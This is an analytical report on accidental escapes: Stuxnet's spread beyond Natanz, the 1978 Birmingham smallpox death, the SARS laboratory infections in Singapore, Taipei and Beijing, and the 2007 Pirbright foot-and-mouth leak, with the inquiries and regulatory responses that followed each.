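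Stuxnet could have started outside Natanz and still escaped from it. If a contractor had carried the worm into Natanz and an engineer had carried it out, the logs of later copies would begin with the contractor but also list computers at Natanz. Neither Symantec nor Kaspersky describes such a path, and Kaspersky traced the largest outbreak from an automation company to a steel maker. Because so many infections are untraced, some other copy may have left Natanz on a laptop, but the worldwide spread can be explained without it.

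Schneier's *Another Stuxnet Post* quotes Larry Constantine, a critic of Sanger's account, who objected that Stuxnet could not have escaped over the internet because it could copy itself only across local networks and on removable media. This objection counts against the last step of that account, but an infected laptop could still have spread the worm to the next office network it joined. Constantine also said that Stuxnet was never widespread, which is hard to reconcile with 100,000 infected computers.

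The claim that a programming error caused the spread is also doubtful. Kaspersky also blamed "certain errors or design flaws" but did not identify any, and the worm spread by routes that its developers had added on purpose. Symantec thought the developers might have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach the target, and the cap and the expiry date suggest that they expected some. But they are very unlikely to have wanted an outbreak large enough to expose a secret operation, and in that sense the worm escaped.

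### An engineer's question and a Belarusian antivirus company

Somebody submitted a copy of version 0.5 to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody recognised it for years. A better clue appeared in July 2009, about two weeks after the worm infected Neda, one of its first five victims. An engineer there, using the name Behrooz, asked for help on a Siemens user forum because all the PCs at his company were showing the same error in a Step 7 file. He suspected a virus on USB sticks, since files he moved on CD or DVD caused no trouble. Hot Air's *An unprecedented look at Stuxnet, the world's first digital weapon* (2014) reprints the episode from Zetter's book.

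Behrooz correctly identified the affected software and how the problem was spreading, but security researchers didn't find the worm until almost eleven months later. His post is also evidence that Stuxnet caused trouble at companies it was not meant to sabotage.

Zetter (2011) described in *Wired* how VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, discovered Stuxnet after Sergey Ulasen's team examined a client's infected computer. On 17 June 2010 the company reported a worm that spread from USB sticks through an unpatched flaw in Windows. By then, the earliest known copy of the 1.x versions was a year old. Attackers had used the same flaw in another malicious program in November 2008, and in April 2009 a security magazine had published a second flaw, in the Windows printing service, which Microsoft had also left unpatched.

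Because the worm searched for Siemens software, people first took it for a tool to steal industrial designs, and Symantec recalled in a 2010 post that this impression was hard to change. Symantec started investigating on 13 July. On 6 August, fifty days after VirusBlokAda's report, it explained that the worm could reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes.

### Responses that reached the victims but not the authors

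Software companies responded within weeks. Parts of Stuxnet carried a digital certificate stolen from the chip company Realtek, which made them look like legitimate software. Verisign revoked the certificate on 16 July. The next day the security company Eset found a component with a certificate from another company, JMicron, and Verisign revoked that one on 22 July. Microsoft patched the USB flaw on 2 August and the printing flaw on 14 September. Symantec worked with CERT and others to notify infected organisations.

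Defenders also redirected the addresses of the worm's two servers, so its creators could no longer send instructions to infected computers. This was a sensible way to stop an attacker, but it also meant the creators could not recall the worm.

None of these measures required Stuxnet's developers to change how they worked. Morris faced a university inquiry and a criminal trial, but no government has published an inquiry into how Stuxnet spread. So outsiders do not know who approved the wider spreading, whether anyone on the project objected, or whether anyone had the authority to stop it.

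The 2025 hearing did not fill this gap. Congress held it to improve the protection of American infrastructure, and the recommendations in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The World's First Digital Weapon* (2025) were for defenders, including renewing a law on sharing threat information and continuing security grants to state and local governments. The criticism in Control Global's *Unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* (2025) was also about defence. The article complained that the witnesses had talked only about network security, although Stuxnet did its damage by manipulating a physical process.

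Nobody can say whether escapes became rarer after Stuxnet without knowing how many such operations governments run, and outsiders can count only the programs that someone finds. *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, June 2026) reports another such program, which corrupted calculations, probably to hold back Iran's nuclear work.

Stuxnet is still available to anyone who wants to study or adapt it. According to Amir (2026), in *How the mighty have fallen*, somebody posted a reconstruction of its source code online in September 2026, apparently produced from decompiled copies with the help of AI. The original program was written to stop spreading after June 2012, but anyone who rebuilds it can leave out the date check.

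## Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

The last known person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977. Less than a year later, Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught it. She did not handle the virus, but her Anatomy Department studio and darkroom were one floor above the university's smallpox laboratory.

People catch smallpox by breathing in the virus, and the first symptoms usually appear 10 to 12 days later. Variola major is the dangerous form, and variola minor is much milder. Vaccination gives almost complete protection for about two years, after which the protection weakens. Parker had last been vaccinated in 1966.

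### The outbreaks of 1966 and 1973

The microbiologist R. A. Shooter led the government's inquiry into Parker's infection. As Shooter (1980) recounted in *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, another photographer who used the same studio and darkroom had caught smallpox in February 1966. He had variola minor and was probably the first of 73 people infected in an outbreak that doctors mistook for chickenpox until late April. Nobody died. Smallpox was still common abroad, so officials assumed a traveller had brought it in, and neither the university nor the health authority held a formal inquiry. The head of the virology department did invite two outside experts to inspect the laboratory, and both were satisfied. A visiting American observer noted that nobody had checked whether ventilation connected the two floors.

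Shooter's group found notes showing that laboratory staff had grown variola minor between 7 and 10 February 1966, eight to eleven days before the photographer fell ill. They thought the laboratory was the likely source, but twelve years later they could not prove it.

*Smallpox and Its Eradication*, WHO's history of the campaign against the disease, lists the 1966 outbreak as a suspected laboratory link and three other British outbreaks as definite ones. The earliest was a single case in Liverpool in 1949. In the next, a technician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine visited a neighbouring laboratory on 28 February 1973 and watched someone harvest smallpox virus from eggs on an open bench. She fell ill on 11 March and went into a general hospital ward. Nobody suspected smallpox until 22 March, when a friend from work took scrapings from her skin and colleagues examined them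 under an electron microscope. By then she had infected a couple visiting the patient in the next bed, and both died. A nurse who looked after them caught the disease but survived.

An inquiry led by the barrister P. J. Cox recommended that a permanent group of experts list the most dangerous pathogens and write a code of practice for handling them. Meanwhile, an interim code for smallpox called for safety cabinets and for offering vaccination to everyone who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory. The government accepted the main recommendations in principle (Hansard, 1974). The expert group, the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group (DPAG), first met in November 1975. Laboratories took part in its scheme voluntarily.

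The University of Birmingham acted on the vaccination advice at first. In July 1973 a committee decided to offer the vaccine to every department in the medical school. But the policy lapsed, staff in Anatomy could not remember being offered the vaccine, and the university's 1977 vaccination rules did not include them.

### Thirteen days to a diagnosis

| Date in 1978 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Parker has a headache and muscle pains but goes to work |
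| 15 or 16 August | A rash appears; her doctor prescribes an antibiotic |
| 18 August | The doctor's partner blames the rash on the antibiotic and stops it |
| 21 August | Parker moves to her parents' home |
| 24 August | Her parents' doctor sends her to hospital, where staff suspect smallpox; an electron microscope shows a pox virus that evening |
| 5 September | Her father dies of a heart attack |
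| 7 September | Her mother falls ill with smallpox |
| 11 September | Parker dies |
| 22 September | Her mother leaves hospital, having recovered |

Staff on the laboratory's floor carried cards so that doctors would know what they worked near. Parker worked upstairs, where staff were not given cards, so her doctors had no particular reason to think of smallpox.

The hospital sent her samples to the regional smallpox laboratory, which was below her studio. Henry Bedson, the internationally respected pox virus researcher who headed the laboratory, examined them himself. He died by suicide in early September.

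Health officials identified about 290 people who might have had contact with Parker, vaccinated them and kept them under observation at home. Her 77-year-old father developed a fever but no rash before he died, and WHO's history does not count him as a smallpox case. Her mother was vaccinated on the day of the diagnosis and became only mildly ill. Nobody else caught the disease. Shooter praised the officials' speed but thought chance had also helped prevent a wider outbreak.

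### How the staff worked

The laboratory had a small inner room for smallpox and a larger outer room for related animal viruses. Staff were supposed to do all open work with smallpox virus in the inner room's safety cabinet, which drew air inwards and filtered it. They were also supposed to disinfect everything before it left that room. The cabinet worked well when investigators tested it after the outbreak.

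But the staff said they did much of the work outside the cabinet. Because it was too small, they sucked infected fluid from culture dishes on the open bench, sometimes from 90 dishes in one session. The incubators, the freezer and a centrifuge were in the outer room, so they often walked out in the middle of a job, still wearing the gloves and gowns they had worn to handle the virus. They carried infected eggs and cultures between the rooms in unsealed containers, and they sterilised their gowns once a week instead of after each use.

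These habits developed as the work expanded. By March 1977 staff estimated that work with smallpox virus had tripled. WHO was reducing the number of laboratories that held the virus, and Bedson had agreed to stop smallpox work at the end of 1978. In May he obtained 22 more strains to study before the deadline, and the pace of work rose again, perhaps as much as tenfold. Because nobody reconsidered the safety arrangements, the plan to end the work helped to increase the risk in the meantime.

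Bedson was responsible for safety in his laboratory and also chaired the university committee on dangerous pathogens, which had not met since February 1977. After he took charge of the department in 1975, teaching and administration left him little time for the laboratory. A researcher who began smallpox work that year said he had never supervised her while she handled live virus. A trainee who had come straight from school was allowed to work with the live virus after nine months.

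### Two inspections

DPAG's inspector spent half a day at the laboratory in February 1976. Nobody was working in the smallpox room during the visit. The inspector tested the airflow in the cabinet but otherwise largely accepted Bedson's assurances. He did not compare the laboratory with the new safety code item by item, and nobody mentioned the 1966 outbreak.

The laboratory lacked the airlock, shower, changing area and double-ended steriliser that the code called for. DPAG, of which Bedson was a member, recommended approval anyway, partly because he was known to be careful and was expected to supervise a few named staff, and partly because the department had a thorough vaccination programme. Vaccination protected the staff but not the people upstairs. It probably also removed a warning, since the staff were unlikely to fall ill if a leak contaminated the laboratory.

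The approval required the laboratory to seek new clearance if its staff, facilities or work changed significantly. All three changed, but Bedson did not ask for clearance, and DPAG had no programme of repeat inspections to detect the changes.

WHO inspectors visited on 4 May 1978, while the laboratory was working normally. They had "considerable reservations" about it and asked for several improvements, such as wearing gloves for all infectious work in the cabinet. They did not comment on the practices that Shooter later criticised. WHO had already told Bedson that the expected benefit of his research far exceeded the "minimal risk". In June he wrote back that the risks must be minimal, partly because his work had been shrinking since 1973. Shooter found the claim that his work had been shrinking to be untrue.

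On 1 August WHO replied that the laboratory should meet its standards or stop smallpox work as soon as possible. Bedson was on holiday and did not receive the letter until 24 August, the day Parker was diagnosed. Earlier delivery would not have prevented her infection, because she had probably caught the virus in the last week of July. WHO could have asked him in May to stop. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had legal powers to intervene, but neither WHO nor Bedson had told the university or the health department about the inspectors' concerns.

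### The telephone room

The evidence that the virus came from the laboratory is very strong. Parker's virus was indistinguishable from Abid, a strain of variola major that doctors had isolated from a three-year-old boy in Pakistan in 1970. Bedson's laboratory had received Abid in May, and staff worked with it on 24, 25 and 28 July. No smallpox cases were known anywhere else in the world, and Shooter's group found no support for other explanations, such as an infected monkey or virus left in the studio since 1966.

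How the virus reached her is much less certain. A service duct for pipes ran from the laboratory's outer room to a room in Anatomy where Parker telephoned suppliers. The panels over the duct fitted badly at both ends. When investigators released a tracer in the outer room, some of it reached the telephone room. Tracer released in the inner room also reached the telephone room if the door between the inner and outer rooms was open, but much less did when the cabinet's fan was running. Parker used the telephone several times a day in late July. She placed an unusually large number of orders on the 25th, one of the days when staff were handling the Abid strain.

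Shooter judged this the most probable route because it was the only one that seemed to explain why Parker in particular was infected. But the tracer tests showed only that air could travel this route, not that it had carried enough virus to infect someone. Shooter knew of no proven case in which smallpox had spread through the air from laboratory cultures. The closest precedent was an outbreak in a German hospital in 1970, where a patient on the ground floor infected people on the floors above, but a sick person may release far more virus than a culture dish.

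The virus could also have reached Parker on the hands or clothes of a member of the microbiology department who consulted her once or twice in the last week of July. This person went into the outer room on most days and did not wash their hands on leaving. Their visits would also help to explain why Parker was the one who fell ill. Shooter considered this route possible too, and could not rule out that Parker had breathed in the virus in the corridor outside the laboratory.

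### The case against the university

The Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the university, which contested the inquiry's account of the laboratory. Experts testified that airborne infection was unlikely. The magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons, so nobody can tell which part of the prosecution's case failed to persuade them. The university took the dismissal to mean that it was not at fault in any way.

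Shooter had submitted his report in December 1978, but the government published it only in July 1980, once the legal obstacles had gone. In a foreword the minister, Patrick Jenkin, wrote that how the infection happened "remained unexplained". Mark Pallen, who used court transcripts and interviews with the university's barrister for a 2018 book on the outbreak, also disputes Shooter's conclusions.

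The strains still match, but the acquittal makes the findings on working practice less secure than the finding on where the virus came from. Shooter's group could not speak to Parker or Bedson, and the laboratory had closed before they could watch anyone work. They relied on written records, an examination of the rooms and what the staff told them.

The group's recommendations do not depend on the duct theory. It wanted laboratories to be legally required to notify the authorities before holding the most dangerous pathogens. It also wanted yearly reviews, and inspectors who used a checklist and interviewed the people doing the work. It wanted WHO to keep governments better informed about the laboratories WHO dealt with. The group also concluded that rules and skill could not replace physical barriers. An airlock and changing area would have made it much harder to walk in and out of the smallpox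 room in the middle of a job.

### From 75 laboratories to two

WHO was already trying to reduce the number of places from which smallpox could escape. In 1975 it began asking governments and the directors of 823 laboratories whether they held the virus, and its staff searched the medical literature for other possible holders. In May 1976 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, urged laboratories that did not need their stocks to destroy them. WHO asked most holders to destroy their virus or send it to an approved centre.

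The figures below come from *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of WHO's history. The first is from the 1975 survey, and the others are year-end figures.

| Year | Laboratories known to hold smallpox virus |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 |
| 1977 | 18 |
| 1978 | 13 |
| 1979 | 7 |
| 1980 | 6 |
| 1981 | 4 |
| 1982 | 3 |
| 1983 | 2 |

The outbreak sped up the fall in the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus, though most of that fall came before Parker's infection. In 1979 WHO called one meeting on whether research with the virus was still justified and another on laboratory safety, and five of the eight remaining European holders gave up their stocks by the end of that year. A WHO commission recommended allowing no more than four approved centres, with regular inspections. South Africa's health ministry kept its stock longer, until researchers had copied the virus's whole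 genome in harmless fragments and there was little scientific reason to keep live virus.

The last two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, stopped research with live smallpox virus for more than three years while they built new high-containment facilities. The campaign therefore reduced the amount of risky work as well as the number of sites, though how much this lowered the risk is harder to estimate.

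WHO could count only the stocks that people knew about. Several laboratories reported in good faith that they had none, then later found some. In 1979 forgotten virus turned up in California and Tanzania.

In 2014, more than thirty years after the official number of smallpox holders had fallen to two, a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found several vials of the virus that had sat untouched for decades. The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* quotes a review panel's finding that neither NIH nor the Food and Drug Administration had made any one person fully responsible for the storage space and its contents. Researchers knew whom to call in an emergency, but the abandoned samples "did not cause any concern or raise alarms".

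## SARS infections in laboratories, 2003 and 2004

WHO had spent years reducing the number of laboratories that held smallpox virus. By contrast, the SARS epidemic of 2003 led many laboratories to grow the coronavirus that causes the disease or keep samples from patients. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) was a new and often fatal pneumonia. The epidemic ended in July 2003, but over the next ten months people caught SARS in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing.

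According to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004), people with SARS fall ill within about ten days of catching it and, as far as anyone knew then, do not infect others before they have symptoms. One infected worker therefore need not start an outbreak if somebody recognises the disease quickly.

The table draws mainly on Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), who reviewed all three episodes in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

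| | Singapore | Taipei | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Preparing West Nile virus in a room also used for SARS virus | SARS research at biosafety level 4 | Experiments with supposedly inactivated SARS virus |
| Barrier that failed | Separation of the two viruses | A sealed chamber, which a researcher opened to clean up a spill | Inactivation, most probably |
| First symptoms | 26 August 2003 | 8 December 2003 | Early February 2004 |
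| SARS recognised | 8 September 2003 | 16 December 2003 | 22 April 2004 |
| Contacts | 84 traced, 25 of them quarantined | 95 in first reports, 74 by WHO's count | 747 quarantined in Beijing |
| Cases | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Singapore: the wrong virus in the tube

The man who fell ill in Singapore was a 27-year-old doctoral student at the National University of Singapore who worked on West Nile virus, not SARS. He needed a level 3 laboratory to handle a more dangerous strain. His department had none, so he went to the Environmental Health Institute, a government laboratory for mosquito-borne diseases. The Ministry of the Environment and National Environment Agency explained in their *ENV/NEA Statement On Report Of The Review Panel* (2003) that the institute had agreed during the epidemic to grow live SARS virus for people developing diagnostic kits.

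The most detailed account of the student's visits is Gilles Demaneuf's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a review of the three episodes. Demaneuf wrote it for DRASTIC, a group that investigates the origins of COVID-19 and so has a stake in arguments about laboratory leaks. The student had never worked at level 3 before, and the institute gave him 20 minutes of training. On Saturday 23 August, a technician left him tubes of West Nile virus in a safety cabinet, and he spent 20 minutes alone transferring the contents to vials. He had a fever three days later.

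Singapore's health ministry appointed an 11-member panel under Antony Della-Porta, a biosafety expert working with WHO. The panel's report, *Biosafety and SARS Incident in Singapore September 2003*, says that a test on the frozen sample the student had handled found both West Nile and SARS virus. The institute worked with only one strain of SARS virus, and CDC's *Review Panel Concludes that Laboratory was Source of SARS-CoV Infection in Singapore Patient* notes that the student's virus was nearly identical to it. The panel found no sign that he had caught the disease from another person.

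Nobody knows how SARS virus got into the sample. The institute kept no daily record of who used the laboratory or what they did there, so the panel could not establish whether anyone had live SARS virus in the room that Saturday, though it was certainly there two days earlier. The laboratory and its anteroom together measured about 30 square metres, and nobody had fully decontaminated them since they opened in July 2002. SARS cultures had their own incubator, above one that held other viruses.

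The institute's rules required a mask only for work with SARS virus. Because of the contamination, the student did not know he needed one; he thought he was handling West Nile virus. His university supervisor had not checked that he had proper training and a safe place to work. The panel thought that much of this resulted from trust among Singapore's microbiologists, so many of whom had trained or worked at the same university.

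In *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003), WHO praised the surveillance at Singapore General Hospital for detecting the case rapidly. That is fair if detection is measured from the patient's admission on 3 September. But he had already visited the hospital's emergency room, a general practitioner and a Chinese physician, and his first positive test came 13 days after his fever began. Interviews after his admission revealed that he had been in a laboratory where people worked with SARS virus.

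### Taipei: a shortcut before a flight

The Taipei laboratory belonged to the Taiwanese military's Institute of Preventive Medical Research and operated at a higher standard, biosafety level 4. According to Demaneuf's reconstruction from press reports and a database of laboratory infections, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel was working there alone on 6 December when he found a torn waste bag leaking inside a sealed transport chamber.

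He should have disinfected the chamber with hydrogen peroxide vapour, which would have reached the spill with the door shut but takes several hours. He was due to fly to Singapore the next day for a conference on SARS, so he used an alcohol spray instead. The gloves built into the chamber did not reach the spill, so he opened the door and, when he still could not reach it, put his head inside. He was exposed to the virus while wearing an ordinary mask and surgical gloves but no gown.

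He felt tired and sore in Singapore on 8 December and developed a fever on the night of the 10th, after flying home. He told the clinic at his institution that he had influenza. He then missed six days of work, and nobody followed up. He suspected SARS but stayed at home because he was afraid of disgracing his laboratory and his country. He went to hospital on 16 December, after his father threatened to kill himself if he did not.

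None of the officer's contacts fell ill. Dhawan and colleagues wrote that WHO's investigators found that staff worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours and had no procedure for reporting accidents. The laboratory had no record that the officer was there on the day of the spill, because he had lost his access card and borrowed someone else's.

### Beijing: a sick nurse and a dead mother

The National Institute of Virology in Beijing was part of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention. On 7 March 2004, a 26-year-old graduate student from Anhui province began a short placement in its viral diarrhoea department. She worked on two common viruses and always said she had never entered the level 3 laboratory.

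She fell ill on 25 March, and four days later a Beijing hospital admitted her with pneumonia. Her mother came to look after her, and on 2 April they took a long-distance train home to Anhui. The mother developed a fever on 8 April and died on 19 April.

A 20-year-old nurse who had cared for the student in Beijing had also fallen ill. She passed the disease to her parents and aunt, and to a retired doctor in the same ward and the doctor's daughter-in-law. China reported the nurse as a SARS case on 22 April, and the student and her mother the next day. WHO found that by then seven hospitals had treated or assessed patients in open wards. Nobody at the institute had raised the alarm, and the authorities found the link to it by tracing the illnesses of the nurse and the student's mother back to the student, who had worked there.

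The first report came 28 days after the student's symptoms began. Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons for Global Public Health* (2004) reprints a statement in which WHO praised the response after 22 April, when officials traced contacts within hours. WHO also criticised the earlier delay, during which the virus passed through two generations of patients.

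A second researcher, a 31-year-old man in the student's department, went into hospital on 17 April. Demaneuf reports that the man had last met the student briefly in a corridor, about 15 days before his symptoms began. That is longer than the incubation period, so he had probably caught the virus separately. The official count was nine people: the two researchers, the mother, the nurse and the nurse's five contacts.

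In May investigators tested the institute's staff for antibodies and found that two more people had been infected. Both had been ill in early February, a month before the student arrived, and neither had infected anyone else.

### Virus that nobody had checked was dead

Investigators were puzzled at first because neither of the April patients was known to have used the live SARS virus that the institute had experimented with in February and March. WHO reported in a *Disease Outbreak News* bulletin of 5 May that no single source or mistake seemed likely to explain both infections. Two weeks later, WHO blamed breaches of safety procedures that had occurred on at least two occasions, as Parry (2004) reported in *Breaches of safety regulations are probable cause of recent SARS outbreak*.

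By July WHO thought it more likely that the four infected staff had caught SARS from virus that had not been fully inactivated. All four had worked in the same general laboratory. Nobody was known to have used live SARS virus there, but several times early in 2004 researchers had brought in virus that the institute had inactivated in its level 3 laboratory, without anyone testing whether the inactivation had worked. The dates matched the times when the four had probably been infected.

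This evidence is circumstantial, whereas in Singapore the panel had found the virus in the tube. WHO considered an untested inactivation method the most likely cause but could not rule out others, and in July it was still asking for a proper check of the method.

Accounts also differ on where the treatment took place. WHO placed it in the level 3 laboratory. The Chinese health ministry's findings, as Demaneuf summarises them, criticised staff for breaking a rule requiring inactivation in a suitable laboratory or a safety cabinet. Chinese journalists reported that a doctoral student had carried samples from a refrigerator in the corridor straight to an ordinary room with an electron microscope. The refrigerator was in the corridor because the laboratory was too crowded. If the journalists were right, the faulty chemical treatment was not the only failure, because the virus was already outside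 containment.

The accounts agree about the treatment. The ministry found that staff had adopted a new method that no scientific committee had validated, and that the department's director had approved it without authority. The staff had no plan for verifying the method and no record of any check. Laboratories usually check by adding treated material to living cells and watching whether virus grows.

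WHO's guidelines from before the escapes allowed researchers to handle virus at biosafety level 2 if it was "known" to be inactivated. This condition was sensible, but it depended on someone having tested the virus to confirm that it was inactivated.

### What a fever check would have caught

Routine health surveillance of staff would probably have prevented the Beijing outbreak. In early February, two people from one laboratory at an institute that worked with SARS virus had a SARS-like illness, and one of them spent two weeks in hospital. The ministry found that nobody had reported or acted on these illnesses. If the institute had tested both people for SARS, it could have closed the laboratory about four weeks before the student started her placement. The nine later infections, including the fatal one, can all be traced to people who worked there after that.

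A useful health check scheme covers everyone who enters the building and gives them something to show a doctor. A scheme limited to people who handled live SARS virus would have left out the student, just as Birmingham's warning cards left out Janet Parker, who worked upstairs. The Singapore institute had no compulsory health follow-up even for its own staff, and the man who fell ill there was a visitor.

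Surveillance would have helped less in Singapore and Taipei, because it cannot prevent the first infection and each incident involved only one. But it would have shortened the delays. In Taipei, a telephone call on the first day of the officer's absence might have been enough, if he had answered honestly. Fevers are common, so any such scheme sends many people with influenza for tests they turn out not to need. That seems acceptable for a laboratory working with a virus that had just caused an international epidemic.

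### Which changes matched the causes

Singapore closed the laboratory, and the panel advised keeping it closed until an outside audit had approved the repairs, the training and a new risk assessment. The recommendation that most directly addressed the cause was to destroy every virus stock grown there while SARS virus was present, since any of them might contain it too. The panel also called for a daily log, a computerised inventory of stocks and training that tested competence.

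The review panel also looked beyond the one laboratory, partly because Singapore was about to open some 16 new level 3 laboratories. The Singapore Ministry of Health's *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003) summarises the panel's proposals for national legislation, certification and regular audits. Singapore later introduced laws and an accreditation system. Chan's *Control of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome in Singapore* (2005) reports that it also made level 3 compulsory for growing SARS virus. That rule would not have protected the student, who caught SARS in a level 3 laboratory.

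Taiwan had no national biosafety regulations before the accident. It closed the military laboratory for a time, disinfected it twice and retrained the staff to address the botched clean-up. WHO experts visited five other laboratories in January 2004. The authorities also barred the officer from applying for research funds. The penalty was understandable because he had broken the rules, but he had hidden his illness for fear of disgrace, and punishing him gave the next infected researcher another reason to do the same.

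WHO began revising its SARS guidance after the Singapore case and published the new version on 18 December 2003, two days after the Taipei diagnosis. It emphasised surveillance for laboratory infections, which was the right advice for Beijing. China's health ministry told laboratories the same day to tighten their control of the virus, and it then inspected level 3 laboratories around the country. Chinese reporters later learned that officials had found problems at the Institute of Virology itself in February 2004 and asked for a plan to correct them, but that the institute's parent agency had not taken the request seriously. The advice and an inspection both came before the Beijing outbreak, but no one stopped the institute's work while the problems remained.

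The authorities closed the institute on 23 April. In July they punished five senior officials, including Li Liming, the head of the parent agency (Zhang 2004, *Officials punished for SARS virus leak*). Li and his deputy resigned. The director who had approved the untested method was also punished, so the penalties were at least aimed at people with real responsibility. But Demaneuf found that several of those punished kept or later regained senior posts, and removing managers does not ensure that staff test virus samples.

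WHO's recommendations that July came closest to addressing the cause. It advised laboratories to validate their inactivation methods, adopt new ones only after rigorous testing, and handle even inactivated SARS virus at biosafety level 2 or above with protective equipment. This last precaution leaves a barrier in place if the test is wrong. WHO also wanted fewer laboratories to hold the virus. Taylor, Wentworth and colleagues (2005) recalled in *SARS Coronaviruses and Highly Pathogenic Influenza Viruses* that the escapes set off considerable discussion about limiting research on live SARS virus worldwide.

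In November 2004 China's State Council issued national regulations for laboratories that handle pathogens. Level 3 and level 4 laboratories now needed national accreditation, as well as government approval for experiments with the most dangerous pathogens. At least two people had to work together on such experiments, and laboratory heads had to report staff whose symptoms matched the disease they were studying. The reporting rule covered illnesses like those that everyone had overlooked in February. The accreditation and approval rules addressed crowding, poor supervision and unapproved projects, but an accredited laboratory can still send out a pathogen that it wrongly believes is dead, as an American army laboratory later did with anthrax.

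## Foot-and-mouth disease from Pirbright, 2007

Foot-and-mouth disease is a viral infection of cattle, pigs, sheep and other cloven-hoofed animals. It causes fever and painful blisters in the mouth and on the feet, and it spreads very quickly through a herd. Dhawan and colleagues note that people rarely catch it, and then only mildly, so the first victims of a leak are likely to be farm animals. Checking laboratory staff for fever could have revealed the Beijing SARS infections early, but it is little use for detecting a foot-and-mouth leak.

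Foot-and-mouth disease broke out in the summer of 2007 near Pirbright in Surrey, home to the only site in the UK licensed to work with the live virus. An outbreak in 2001, caused by infected imports, had led to the slaughter of more than four million animals and cost the country about £8 billion. This time the government banned livestock movements within hours of the diagnosis. It also commissioned four reviews. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated breaches at the site, and Brian Spratt of Imperial College London led a review of its safety. Bill Callaghan then examined the regulations, and Iain Anderson examined the government's handling of the outbreak.

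### Two organisations and one drain

A public funding body, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, owned the Pirbright site and leased it to the Institute for Animal Health, which researched and diagnosed animal diseases. The institute sublet part of the site to Merial, a company that made vaccines. In July 2007 both were using the foot-and-mouth strain O1 BFS 1860, which scientists did not believe was circulating in nature. The institute handled small amounts in safety cabinets, while Merial grew 12,000 litres during the fortnight in which the first cattle probably caught the disease.

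Each organisation disinfected its liquid waste with chemicals and released it into its own pipe. The pipes joined and ran to a treatment plant that the institute managed, where caustic soda was meant to kill any remaining virus. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), which licensed the site, counted the drains as part of the high-containment area because the waste in them might still be infectious.

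Chemical disinfection usually leaves a small fraction of a virus alive. If the same fraction survives, a 6,000-litre batch of waste leaves 6,000 times as much live virus as one litre of the same strength. In *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, Spratt (2007) was not convinced that Merial's disinfection was fully effective or that anyone had validated it. Merial's site director agreed that live virus probably entered the drain. The institute's biosafety officer did not seem to know this, although the institute ran the plant the drain led to.

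The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) summarises the route that its investigators thought most likely.

| Step | Intended barrier | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Live virus leaves Merial in waste water | Chemical disinfection | Some virus probably survived |
| Waste water leaks into the soil | Sealed pipes and manholes | Cracked pipes, tree roots growing into them and unsealed manholes; heavy rain in July may have made the leak worse |
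| Vehicles pick up the soil | Control of traffic on the site | Construction vehicles came and went fairly freely close to the drains, and the site kept incomplete records |

Some of these vehicles then drove along a road that passes the first infected farm, about 4.5 kilometres from the site. HSE thought the contaminated soil had left Pirbright between 20 and 25 July, according to a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2007). The trade magazine Building reported that the crews were working on roads and drains for a £121 million redevelopment of the institute. This project, which was meant to replace the run-down laboratories, probably helped the virus escape.

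The evidence is much better for some steps than for others. Investigators inspected the damaged pipes, but Spratt stressed that there was no experimental evidence that virus from Merial had contaminated the ground around them. According to his review, the virus survives on soil for no more than three days in summer, so the vehicles would have had to carry it out soon after it leaked. The dates fit that timing, but the records were too incomplete to trace every vehicle.

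The case for the drains therefore rests partly on the weakness of the other explanations. HSE found no evidence that the air filters or solid waste disposal had failed, or that staff had acted maliciously. A worker could have carried the virus out on their body or clothes. One Merial employee had an allotment beside one of the farm's fields, but Spratt thought it very unlikely that this person had caused the outbreak.

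### Sequencing identified the site but not the culprit

The farmer noticed a sick animal on 29 July and called the animal health authorities on 2 August. The next day a government vet sent samples to the Institute for Animal Health, which reported a positive result at 17:50. Within 24 hours the institute's scientists had also identified the strain from its genetic sequence. The only site in the country known to hold that strain was Pirbright, where they worked, so it was the likely source. Merial stopped using live virus that day.

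An independent laboratory then found that the outbreak virus differed from the stock in use at Merial at five positions in its genetic sequence and from the institute's stock at six. Foot-and-mouth virus makes about one copying error each time it replicates, so a difference of one position could not show which stock the outbreak virus came from. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) reported that HSE still thought it likely that live virus had entered the drains from Merial. HSE also found that Merial had met its obligation to treat waste before releasing it, which suggests that the obligation was too weak.

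The institute told Anderson that it had a smaller part in decisions early in the outbreak because it was under investigation. With only one expert laboratory to turn to, the government most needed help from the institute just when it had reason to suspect it of causing the outbreak.

### The outbreak that ended twice

Vets found infection at a second farm on 6 August and then nothing more for five weeks. On 8 September, the earliest date that European law allowed, the chief veterinary officer declared the outbreak over and Defra lifted the remaining restrictions. Three days later a farmer six kilometres outside the former surveillance zone reported a suspected case, and tests confirmed it on 12 September.

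Copying errors accumulate as the virus spreads, so scientists can compare complete genomes from different farms and work out the probable order of infection. Cottam, Wadsworth and colleagues did this during the outbreak and reported the results in *Transmission Pathways of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Virus in the United Kingdom in 2007* (2008). The September viruses descended from those of August, so there had been no second escape. But the virus from the new farm did not appear to have come directly from either of the first two, so it had probably passed through another infected farm that had not been identified.

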